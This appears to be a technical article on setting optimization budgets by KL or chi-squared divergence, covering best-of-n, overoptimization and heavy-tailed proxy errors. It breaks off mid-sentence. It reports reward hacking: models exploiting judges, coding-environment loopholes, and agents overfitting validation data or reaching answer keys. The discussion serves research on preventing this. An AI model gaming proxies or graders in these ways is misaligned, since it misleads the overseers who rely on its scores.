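# Setting optimization budgets in advance by distance from a reference system

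## What it means to fix an optimization budget before searching

An optimization budget is a limit, chosen before the search for improvements begins, on how far or how hard developers may push an AI system toward a higher score. Developers need a limit because they can rarely measure what they want directly, so they search for changes that do well on a substitute that is easier to measure but has errors. A little searching mostly finds real improvements. As the search continues, it also finds changes that score well only because of the measure's errors, and past some point the score may keep rising while the system gets worse.

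The practice is best established in post-training, when developers adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text so that it gives answers people prefer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe a "consensus recipe" for this stage, which is to keep the adjusted model within a pre-specified divergence of a reference model. The same reasoning applies to searches that change the instructions and code around the model but not the model itself.

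### The parts of the problem in one example

Consider a company that runs a support assistant, a language model that answers customers' questions about bills and refunds. The current version is the reference system, the point where the search starts and from which distance is measured. The true quality of an answer is how well it solves the customer's problem. To establish this, an experienced employee has to read the conversation, check the account and perhaps wait to see whether the customer writes again. For everyday use, the company therefore relies on an automatic judge, a second model that grades an answer within a second or so. This grade is the proxy score. The judge is a reward model if the company trained it on examples of which answers people preferred, but it could also be an ordinary language model with written grading instructions.

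A search is any procedure that tries alternatives and keeps the ones with high proxy scores. The simplest kind, best-of-n, leaves the assistant unchanged. For each question, it draws n answers from the assistant (say, sixteen), grades them all and sends the customer the one with the highest grade. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) call it the default recipe for improving outputs at serving time, since it needs no retraining.

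Later the company lets an optimizer rewrite the assistant's prompt, and then its code. Both are part of the assistant's harness, which *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything around the model that lets it carry out tasks: its instructions, tools, memory and the logic that decides what runs next. A harness search proposes a change, runs the changed assistant on a set of tasks and keeps the change if the score goes up. A mistake here can do more harm than in best-of-n, where a badly chosen answer affects one customer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a bad instruction in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of future answers.

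The form of the budget depends on the search. For best-of-n, it can be the number of answers drawn per question. For a prompt or harness search, it can be the number of versions evaluated or the amount of text and code the optimizer may change. For training, it is usually a limit on how far the model's output probabilities may move.

### Rise, peak and fall

Suppose the judge gives somewhat too much credit to long, apologetic answers. This hardly matters with two candidates per question, because both are ordinary answers and the better one wins more often than not, as long as the grade is related to quality. With a thousand candidates, the winner comes from the top of the judge's scale, and an answer can get there by being excellent or by containing whatever the judge overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare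 this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. According to Gui and colleagues, with 64 candidates, about half of all selections come from the top one percent of the judge's ranking. A flaw within that one percent would barely change the judge's average accuracy, but it could determine about half the answers that customers see.

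Wahi gives a small example that one can work out exactly. A system has five possible outputs, with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent. Their true qualities are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Their proxy scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, so the proxy is about right for the three common outputs and far too generous to the two rare ones. Best-of-n then gives the following averages:

| Candidates drawn (n) | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
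|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight candidates, the system returns the best output more than half the time. With 64, at least one of the two overrated outputs appears in 93 percent of draws, and the system returns an overrated output whenever one appears. With 1,024, it almost always returns a nearly worthless output, the one with the highest proxy score, and true quality is below its starting level.

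As the amount of search increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while true quality rises to a peak and then falls. The amount of search at the peak is the peak budget, and searching beyond it is overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured such curves for language models, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The late stage of overoptimization can be obvious in a trained model's output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but badly wrong.

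This shape is common, but not every flawed proxy produces it. If a judge inflates every grade by the same amount, it still ranks the answers perfectly, so best-of-n under that judge never makes the answers worse. Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible courses for true quality: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and decline from the start.

How often each one occurs varies a good deal between settings. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports some 30,000 experiments in small simulated environments, 19.3 percent of which showed a rise followed by a fall. Gui and colleagues examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, with up to 32 candidates per question. One pairing clearly rose and then fell, peaking at just two candidates. Three others declined from the first extra candidate. All four involved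 writing code. Some of the remaining pairings might still start to decline beyond 32 candidates.

Training can also go wrong early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a legal-reasoning model through reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.50 to 0.33. The sample is small, and accuracy may have improved before step 15, but any useful peak ended very early in the run. Quality can also stay flat while the proxy score rises. Wahi reports that a prompt change raised a judge's pass rate for written rationales from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by copying the judge's vocabulary, but did not change the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job.

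The value of a budget depends on how quality changes with more search. If quality rises and then falls, a well-chosen limit keeps most of the gain. If it only rises, any limit gives up some quality, and if it falls from the start, it is best not to search at all.

### Measuring how far a system has moved

A count of candidates makes sense only for methods that draw candidates. The usual general-purpose measure is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two systems assign to the same outputs. Write P(x) for the probability of output x under the optimized system and Q(x) for its probability under the reference. Then

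KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln[P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. In words, take the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, and average those logarithms over the outputs that the optimized system produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the support assistant can give only two answers to a question about a late refund, a short one with the payment date and a long one full of apologies. The reference system gives each answer half the time. After optimization against the judge, the long answer appears 80 percent of the time and the short one 20 percent.

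- The long answer contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.8 × 0.470 = 0.376.
- The short answer contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.2 × (−0.916) = −0.183.

The total is 0.193 nats. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and ln 2, or 0.693, if the assistant had switched entirely to the long answer. A budget of 0.193 nats would therefore let this assistant move to 80/20 at most. More generally, the developer looks for the system with the highest expected proxy score among those whose divergence from the reference is at most the budget, K.

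KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, as Lambert notes. Swapping the two systems in the example gives 0.223 nats instead of 0.193. KL divergence also measures only how much behavior has changed, not whether it has improved. If the assistant had moved to 80 percent short answers, which customers might well prefer, the divergence would again be 0.193 nats.

### Why set the limit beforehand

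One alternative to a fixed budget is to monitor the search and stop when quality starts to fall, but the most readily available signals don't reliably show when that happens. The proxy score is always available without extra work, but in the five-output example it rises from 0.78 to 0.93 and then to 1.00 while true quality collapses, and nothing in the proxy scores marks the peak in true quality. Waiting for the proxy to level off does not help, because, as Wahi observes, deterioration may begin before the proxy stops improving. Training loss, the error figure reported during a training run, is also a poor signal. In the generated workloads of *EvalStop* (2026), loss flattened at a similar point in healthy runs and in runs that exploited the reward. A rule that stopped runs on a loss plateau was right only about 52 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for a rule that used periodic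 evaluations.

Periodic evaluations of true quality work, but they take time and money. The support company would need its experienced employees to grade a fresh batch of answers at every check. Checking less often saves labor but delays detection. When *EvalStop* spaced its evaluations at every 30 percent of a run, early stopping came so late that it saved less than one percent of the time.

The company can do less grading by properly grading one batch of tasks, keeping it out of the search and consulting it repeatedly. This held-out set gives an unbiased estimate as long as the system under test does not depend on it, but repeated consultation creates that dependence. If the company tries forty prompts, looks at the held-out result each time and keeps the best one, part of that prompt's lead is luck with those particular tasks. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*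 (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) lists "checking a stopping condition" among the uses that make a held-out set unreliable in this way.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish three reasons a change can look like an improvement when it isn't. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, many rounds of testing give more chances for error, and later candidates build on what earlier results revealed about the test set. They had a language model propose changes to a classification program for 200 rounds, using the same evaluation set each time. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 examples the search had not used. Under the worst acceptance rule, 20.7 percent of accepted changes were not improvements.

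The damage to the end result was much smaller. The reused set overstated the final gain of roughly seven percentage points by less than half a point. This fits a wider pattern that Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) discuss in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, which is that machine-learning benchmarks have survived years of reuse better than theory would suggest. But when they gave their own research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs, the score at 38 of 102 checkpoints was more than 10 percent better than on untouched data. A few looks at a held-out set probably do little harm, but optimizing hard against it can do more. Wang and colleagues therefore use three separate sets of tasks, one for the search, one for choosing among its results and one for the final measurement.

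Setting the limit in advance avoids these problems by moving the expensive measurement earlier. The company still has to learn how true quality responds to search, but it can do so once, on a sample, and then run the real search without measuring true quality along the way.

### What an advance limit gives up

The drawback is that the limit does not change in response to what the search reveals. If the company allows forty prompt versions and the fifth already promises refunds that customers are not entitled to, the limit of forty is no reason to continue. A budget therefore makes sense only as a maximum, and the company can add a few checks before reaching it.

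Even a carefully chosen ceiling will be wrong for many individual runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models to write code in environments with known loopholes and recorded the onset of hacking, the first step at which at least half the outputs exploited a loophole. Onset varied between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset in five others, the prediction was off by 23.5 percent on average. With a simulator fitted to smaller runs, they reduced the error to 11.3 percent without running the recipe at all. Part of the timing is therefore predictable in advance, but the rest is chance, so a fixed limit needs a margin for it.

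Setting a budget with a safety margin lowers quality in runs that would have been fine without it. Karwowski and colleagues derived an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. They also derived theoretical bounds on regret, the reward that such a rule may forgo.

### The decisions in order

To fix a budget, the support company has to make five decisions, each of which depends on the one before. It first chooses a measure: KL divergence, the number of candidates, or the size of the edits to prompt and code. Second, it works out how to convert between measures, because an engineer who controls only the number of answers drawn can't directly apply a limit in nats. Third, it sets the limit by calibrating on a sample for which it knows both the judge's grades and the true quality. Fourth, it decides how to apply the limit, which is fairly simple for answers to a single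 question and harder for a prompt or a harness that changes over many rounds. Finally, when it replaces the judge, upgrades the model or opens a new product line, it has to decide whether the old limit still holds.

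## Choosing the distance to limit

The support company first has to decide whether its budget limits the change in the assistant's answers (KL divergence), the number of candidates tried or the size of the edits. The three often grow together, but any of them can stay small while another becomes large.

### Behavior, search effort and edits

Wahi separates behavioral constraints, which limit changes in a system's outputs or measured performance, from artifact constraints, which limit changes to the text or code itself. A KL limit is a behavioral constraint, while an edit limit is an artifact constraint whose effect on behavior depends on the model. If the optimizer adds "Always offer a refund" to the support prompt, the answer to nearly every billing complaint changes, whereas adding three paragraphs about the company's history may change almost nothing.

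An edit count is a loose measure even of text. Wahi points out that a single edit can replace a large block, that many small edits can add up to a rewrite, and that even a short rule can contain a memorized identifier from the test set. Edits to code can also change what the assistant is able to do. A one-line edit can give an agent access to the file system, and its main effect may be to expose the answer key. KL divergence is sensitive to such changes, because it is infinite if the new assistant has any chance of taking an action that the old one could never take.

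Artifact limits are still useful because anyone can compute them from two versions of a file, and a reviewer can read a short change and reject it. KL divergence requires output probabilities, which hosted models may not provide, and estimates for whole answers can be noisy or take a lot of compute.

For best-of-n, capping the number of candidates limits how far behavior can move from the reference as well as how much effort is spent, because the KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. No such formula exists for prompt and harness searches. Forty evaluated versions could all be near-copies of the original, or the second could be a complete rewrite. The best-of-n formula also bounds only the distance from the system with the prompt that produced the candidates. If the company optimizes its prompt and then draws sixteen answers per question, it can't add the two distances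 to get the total, because the KL divergence between the first and last systems can exceed their sum.

### What a KL limit guarantees

The case for KL divergence rests on a link between distance and error. Let the judge's error on an answer be the proxy score minus the true quality, and suppose that this error always lies in a range of width M. A judge that never overrates an answer by more than 0.7 or underrates one by more than 0.3 has M = 1. Wahi derives the bound

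change in average error ≤ M × √(KL/2),

with KL in nats. The proof has two steps. If a system moves some share of its probability from one set of outputs to another, the average error changes by at most M times that share, which is the total variation distance between the old and new systems. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then shows that the share is at most √(KL/2).

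In the refund example, the assistant moved 30 percent of its probability at a divergence of 0.193 nats. The bound is √(0.193/2), or 31.1 percent, which is close to the actual shift, though it can be much looser in other cases.

The bound also gives a test for real improvement. The change in true quality equals the change in proxy score minus the change in average error, so if the score rises by more than M × √(KL/2), true quality must have risen. With M = 1, the score must rise by more than 0.1 for a system that has moved 0.02 nats, and by more than 0.5 for one that has moved 0.5 nats.

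At 2 nats the square root reaches 1 and the bound equals M, the full width of the range. No average can change by more than that, so from 2 nats upward the bound guarantees nothing. Best-of-n reaches 2 nats at about n = 19, and with the support company's sixteen candidates the bound is already 0.96 M. The company can get a somewhat tighter bound by skipping Pinsker's inequality. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a direct limit on the total variation distance for best-of-n, which is 0.25 for two candidates, 0.78 for sixteen and 0.92 for 64. With sixteen candidates, the average error could still change by 78 percent of its range, so this limit provides little control over it.

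There may also be no finite M. Mroueh notes that most reward models have no maximum score, because their last layer is a plain linear function. If the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large ones are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average error can rise by at most σ × √(2 KL). (The bounded case is the special case σ = M/2.) This bound still limits the error beyond 2 nats, but it allows a large increase, as much as 2σ at 2 nats.

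### When the nearer system is worse

These inequalities limit the damage possible at a given distance, but they don't rank systems by actual damage. Wahi shows this with three outputs that the reference produces equally often. All three have a true quality of 0, but the proxy score of the second is 1, so the reference has an average error of 0.333.

Suppose two optimizers can each keep the reference or switch to one alternative. The first optimizer's alternative has probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, and lies 0.280 nats from the reference. Switching to it takes probability away from the overrated output and lowers the average error to 0.15, so the first optimizer's worst option is to keep the reference, with an average error of 0.333. The second optimizer's alternative has probabilities of 0.333, 0.400 and 0.267, and lies only 0.013 nats away, but switching to it adds probability to the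 overrated output and raises the average error to 0.40. Both moves satisfy the bound, which at 0.013 nats allows a rise of 0.082, compared with an actual rise of 0.067.

The same problem can destroy most of a system's quality within a small budget. In the five-output example used earlier, the proxy overrated two rare outputs. Wahi also tries a proxy that is about right for those two but gives 0.90 to the most common output. That output makes up half of what the reference produces and has a true quality of 0. The optimizer can adjust one setting within fixed limits, as a simple stand-in for a prompt of limited size. It raises the share of the worthless output from 50 to 92 percent. The proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.87 and true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04, within 0.44 nats of the reference, about what best-of-3 can use. With the original proxy, the same setting under the same limits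 moves the system 1.22 nats, and true quality rises to 0.60.

A budget therefore does little to protect against a flaw in answers that the reference already gives often, but such flaws are the easiest to find by other means. If the company's employees grade just twenty ordinary answers, about ten will be the overrated kind.

A system can generally concentrate on a familiar kind of answer without diverging much from the reference. If it keeps only the outputs that made up a share s of the reference's output, the divergence is ln(1/s), so confining itself to a favored 5 percent produces a divergence of about 3 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this weakness in reinforcement learning, where a KL penalty can still let a model collapse onto a few high-reward patterns. The divergence at which overoptimization becomes severe also varies between trained models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*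 (2025) reports severe overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter version of the open model Pythia at KL levels that did not cause it in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion versions.

### Errors with heavy tails

So far the judge's errors have been bounded, or large errors have at least been rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that without such a condition, which they state in terms of heavy tails, a KL limit may not restrain the proxy score at all. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) × P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Financial returns are a familiar example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

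For example, suppose that under the reference system the judge's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, so an error above 10,000 occurs once in a trillion answers. If the optimized system produces such an answer once in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, the average error rises by at least 10 points, and so does the proxy score. The KL divergence is roughly 0.001 × ln(10⁹), or 0.02 nats. If the system instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers, the score still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.

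This works because the benefit of an exploit grows with the size of the error, while the KL divergence it requires grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. When the error has heavy tails, that logarithm grows more slowly than the error. With an exponential tail, the two grow at the same rate, and a gain of 10 points would require about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general statement, including for language models. For any heavy-tailed proxy score and any KL limit, however small, some system within the limit has an arbitrarily high average score. If true quality is light-tailed, a tight limit keeps its average close to the reference's, so the enormous score comes with almost no real gain. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading for a tight limit, because true quality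 can't fall much either. The company mainly loses the improvement it was searching for.

The proof shows that such systems exist, but not whether a search would find them. Kwa and colleagues think a search under a fixed KL cap probably would. They argue that once a few answers have enormous scores, the optimizer gains more by making those answers more extreme than by keeping the rest good, so it uses the permitted KL divergence on the exploit. They support this with an informal model but don't prove it.

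The simplest response is for the company to clip the judge's grades to a fixed range, so that no single answer can dominate the average. Clipping is harmless when extreme scores mean nothing, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose huge gains and losses are real. Clipping would teach the agent to ignore them.

Another reply is that errors may already be light-tailed. If they are, and if they are also independent of true quality and true quality has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal, as did the scores of the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Starling's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. An automated search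 for high-scoring text also found no way to exploit the reward model with a small KL divergence. A system that used the search's best result one percent of the time would incur a divergence of about 13 nats and raise its average score by about 0.02.

These tests covered two small models, and a search can't cover every possible text. The independence condition is the bigger difficulty. Gao and colleagues observed overoptimization in reward models, and if those models were also light-tailed, the likely explanation is a dependence between error and quality. This dependence can be hard to notice. For example, a judge might grade very good and very bad answers exactly right but add random noise to its grades for middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality. With enough noise, though, the highest scores would go to middling answers whose grades the noise had raised, and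 searching harder would stop finding better answers.

### Chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a distance that grows much faster when rare outputs become common. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · [P(x)/Q(x) − 1],

where P is again the optimized system and Q the reference. It averages the ratio of new to old probability, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the refund example it comes to 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the heavy-tailed example, the exploit has become a billion times more likely and appears once in a thousand answers, so χ² is about a million, against 0.02 nats of KL. The more extreme exploit lowers KL further but raises χ² to about 100 million.

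The practical attraction is that the matching guarantee uses an error the company can estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* supplies the inequality behind it:

average error under P ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square error under Q.

The proof in that 2026 paper requires the error to have a finite mean square, but not a maximum. If the employees grade a sample of the old assistant's answers and find a root-mean-square error of 0.1, then at χ² = 3 the new assistant's average error is at most 0.2. The estimate from the sample can still be too low when the errors are heavy-tailed, because the sample may not include the few large errors that make up most of the mean square.

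Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about true quality. Let r be the correlation between proxy score and true quality across the reference's outputs, and measure gains in standard deviations under the reference. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.36, the subtracted term is 0.36, so true quality must have improved if the proxy score has risen by more than 0.36 standard deviations. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a search will raise the proxy score that much.

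*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how KL and chi-squared penalties differ. The reference gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each appear 0.5 percent of the time, and the remaining answers are worthless. A set of 100 labeled pairs contains neither rare answer about 13 percent of the time, and the reward model may then confuse the two. The following results assume that it does and that the penalty has a weight of 0.1. With a KL penalty, the optimized model gives the worthless rare answer 60 percent of the time, and true quality falls from 0.255 to 0.20. Adding a chi-squared penalty (at half the scale defined above) cuts that rate to 3 percent and raises true quality to 0.47. A heavier KL penalty helps, but no weight raises true quality above 0.42 with KL alone.

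The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is smaller in experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as the measure of true quality. The reference scored 16.37. Training without a penalty scored 9.16, training with a KL penalty 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty 16.94. The last two scores differ by less than the KL version's standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs. Both also come from the best weight for each penalty, which one can identify only by measuring true quality.

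In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of insulin dosing, where they measured the distance mattered more than which divergence they used. A KL penalty on the controller's individual actions gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the reference's −72,600, because small changes in each dose added up to very different glucose levels. A KL penalty on the controller's occupancy measure, the distribution of situations and actions it encounters, gave −48,900, and a chi-squared penalty on the same distribution gave −47,600. The two ways of measuring distance are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ for an agent that takes many steps. Occupancy is harder to measure, and the researchers had to train an additional network to distinguish the controller's situations from the reference's.

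In Wahi's five-output example, chi-squared is only 0.71, which gives little warning of the flaw in the common output. Chi-squared is also hard to estimate when exploits are rare, which is when it matters most. If an exploit appears once in a thousand answers, a sample of 500 answers misses it 61 percent of the time, and the estimate then omits nearly all of the divergence.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the approach to Rényi divergences, a family that includes ln(1 + χ²) and approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a limit on any Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy score finite. They also show that best-of-n avoids the unlimited inflation that Kwa and colleagues describe, since its expected score grows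 only as a power of ln n. However, keeping the proxy gain finite doesn't ensure that true quality improves.

### Shifts that an average conceals

Developers usually average KL divergence over inputs, which can hide a large change on a small share of them. Suppose the support company sets a limit of 0.1 nats per question, on average. The optimizer could leave 99 percent of questions untouched and move 10 nats on the remaining one percent, enough to make some answers 22,000 times more likely. If that one percent consists of refund disputes, the assistant has a new refund policy even though the average is still within the limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying their limit to every prompt separately. An easier precaution is to report the divergence for each category of question alongside the average.

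Changes can be just as concentrated within an answer. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, to measure the change at each token (a word or part of a word). More than 83 percent of positions showed almost no change after one training method, and more than 98 percent after a more restrictive one. The few changed positions accounted for the improvement. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers progressively recovered the gain, and inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed it. This change was beneficial, but a harmful change concentrated in the same way would produce an equally small average per token.

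The company should state whether its limit applies per token or per answer. Divergences add up across the tokens of an answer, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over 500 tokens, well past the point where the bounded-error guarantee stops limiting the error.

| Measure | What it bounds | Cost to compute | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Average change in behavior; also the change in average error, if errors are bounded and the limit is below 2 nats | Output probabilities from both systems | Flaws in common answers, heavy-tailed errors, large shifts on a few inputs |
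| Chi-squared divergence | Change in behavior, with much more weight on outputs that were rare; also average error, if its mean square under the reference is known | Output probabilities and large samples; an extra network for multi-step agents | Flaws in common answers, rare exploits missing from the sample |
| Candidates per question | Search effort and, for best-of-n, KL divergence from the current prompt's answers | Almost none | Errors among the top-scoring answers, earlier changes to the prompt |
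| Prompt or harness versions evaluated | Search effort only | Almost none | A single version that changes everything |
| Size of edits | Change in text or code | A comparison of two files | Short edits with large effects, small edits that accumulate |

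## Converting a number of candidates into KL divergence and back

For best-of-n, the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n gives the KL divergence for n candidates, and solving it for n converts a KL divergence back into a number of candidates. It works for any model, question and judge because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

### Deriving the formula

For an answer to a given question, let u be the share of the reference system's output on that question whose proxy score is no higher. An answer with u = 0.9 scores at least as well as 90 percent of what the reference produces. We assume for now that no two draws from the reference ever have the same score. For a single draw, u is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout.

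Best-of-n returns the draw with the highest u. The winner falls below a given level u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's density, n·u^(n−1). Since the reference's density is 1, this is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability, as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves. With four candidates, the top answer becomes four times as likely and the median answer half as likely (4 × 0.5³ = 0.5).

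KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n returns:

KL = average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) = ln n + (n − 1) × average of ln u.

Integration by parts gives the remaining average:

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du = [uⁿ · ln u]₀¹ − ∫₀¹ u^(n−1) du = 0 − 1/n.

Substituting −1/n gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence would be ln n if every winner came from the very top of the ranking. Most winners rank slightly below the top, which reduces the divergence by nearly one nat when n is large.

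| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 |

The last column uses Mroueh's bound on chi-squared, (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which grows roughly as n/2. Together with the earlier chi-squared inequality, this bound limits the judge's average error under best-of-n to n/√(2n − 1) times the root-mean-square error under the reference, or 2.9 times with sixteen candidates. Mroueh also bounds the KL divergence from the reference to best-of-n by n − 1 − ln n. For sixteen candidates that is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the other direction, so anyone setting a limit in nats has to state which direction it applies to.

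### From a budget to a number of candidates

For a budget of K nats, the support company needs the largest n for which the formula gives at most K. Rearranging the formula gives

n = e^(K + 1 − 1/n).

This equation has n on both sides, but a few rounds of substitution solve it. For K = 2, the starting value is e³, or 20.1. Substituting that into the right-hand side gives 19.1, and the next round changes the result by less than 0.1, so the company can draw 19 candidates. Budgets of 0.5, 1 and 5 nats allow 3, 6 and 402 candidates.

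Each additional nat multiplies the number of candidates needed by about 2.7, which makes large budgets impractical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per question to reach the same distance. This comparison covers only distance, because the two methods improve quality by different amounts per nat. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

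Best-of-n also doesn't necessarily achieve the highest expected proxy score possible at its divergence. Balasundaram and Rameshwar compare it with the system that does. For a single output, the two systems match exactly only if scores have a maximum and their shortfall from it is exponentially distributed.

One candidate gives 0 nats and two give 0.19, so best-of-n can't make use of a budget of 0.1. Soft best-of-n can, because it sometimes returns a candidate other than the one with the highest score. Each candidate's chance of selection is proportional to e^(βr), where r is its score and β controls how strongly high scores count. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, estimate the divergence of soft best-of-n as ln n minus the entropy of these selection probabilities. If four candidates have chances of 40, 30, 20 and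 10 percent, the estimate is 1.386 − 1.280, or 0.106 nats. The company would average this estimate over many batches of candidates, and would not need the model's output probabilities.

Phan and colleagues prove that the expected estimate is never below the true divergence. It is also less than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, above the limit of soft best-of-n's divergence as the number of candidates grows. A gap of 0.69 would be large for a budget of 0.1, but their numerical search suggests that the worst case is nearer 0.15.

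*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) offers a variant whose limit the company can set without sampling. It divides each score by a temperature λ, adds random noise from an exponential distribution, and returns the candidate with the highest total. The divergence is at most the smaller of ln n and D²/(2λ²), where D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. If the judge's scores run from 0 to 1, a temperature of 2.24 keeps the divergence within 0.1 nats for any number of candidates.

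### Repeated answers and tied scores

The derivation assumed that no two draws have the same score. Many researchers used the formula as if it were always exact, including Gao and colleagues for their best-of-n curves. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is only an upper bound when a system has a finite number of possible outputs, and shows that it can be far above the true KL divergence.

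Their example has two equally likely outputs, like the short and long answers about the late refund. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring answer only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With two candidates, the assistant gives the higher-scoring answer 75 percent of the time, and the true divergence is 0.13 nats, compared with 0.19 from the formula. With sixteen, it gives that answer almost every time, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats. More candidates can't raise the true divergence above 0.69, but the formula gives 1.84 nats for sixteen candidates and 5.91 for a thousand.

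The discrepancy arises because a common answer takes up a stretch of the ranking. The formula treats the top and bottom of that stretch as different outcomes, with different changes in probability. Since they are the same answer, only the change in its total probability matters, and merging outcomes cannot raise KL divergence. The true divergence cannot exceed ln(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of giving the highest-scoring answer.

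Coarse grades have the same effect even if every answer is worded differently. Mroueh extends the upper bound to judges that give several answers the same score, provided the system chooses among tied answers as the reference would. If the judge only passes or fails answers and passes half of them, the divergence again never exceeds 0.69 nats. The company can calculate the divergence exactly from the share of the reference's answers at each grade. If a share F of the reference's answers to a question gets at most a given grade, and a share G gets a lower one, best-of-n returns an answer with that grade with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. The KL divergence between the old and new grade distributions then equals the divergence between the answer distributions.

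The formula is usually close to the true divergence for long answers and finely graded scores. Beirami and colleagues prove that, if different answers never tie, it is too high by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. With sixteen candidates, the multiplier is 480, so the error is below 0.01 nats if fewer than one pair in 48,000 matches. The formula can be much less accurate for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model, for the capital of France, the formula was well above the true divergence with only about 20 candidates.

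For such cases they propose an estimator that uses ε, the reference's probability of giving the answer that won. It is

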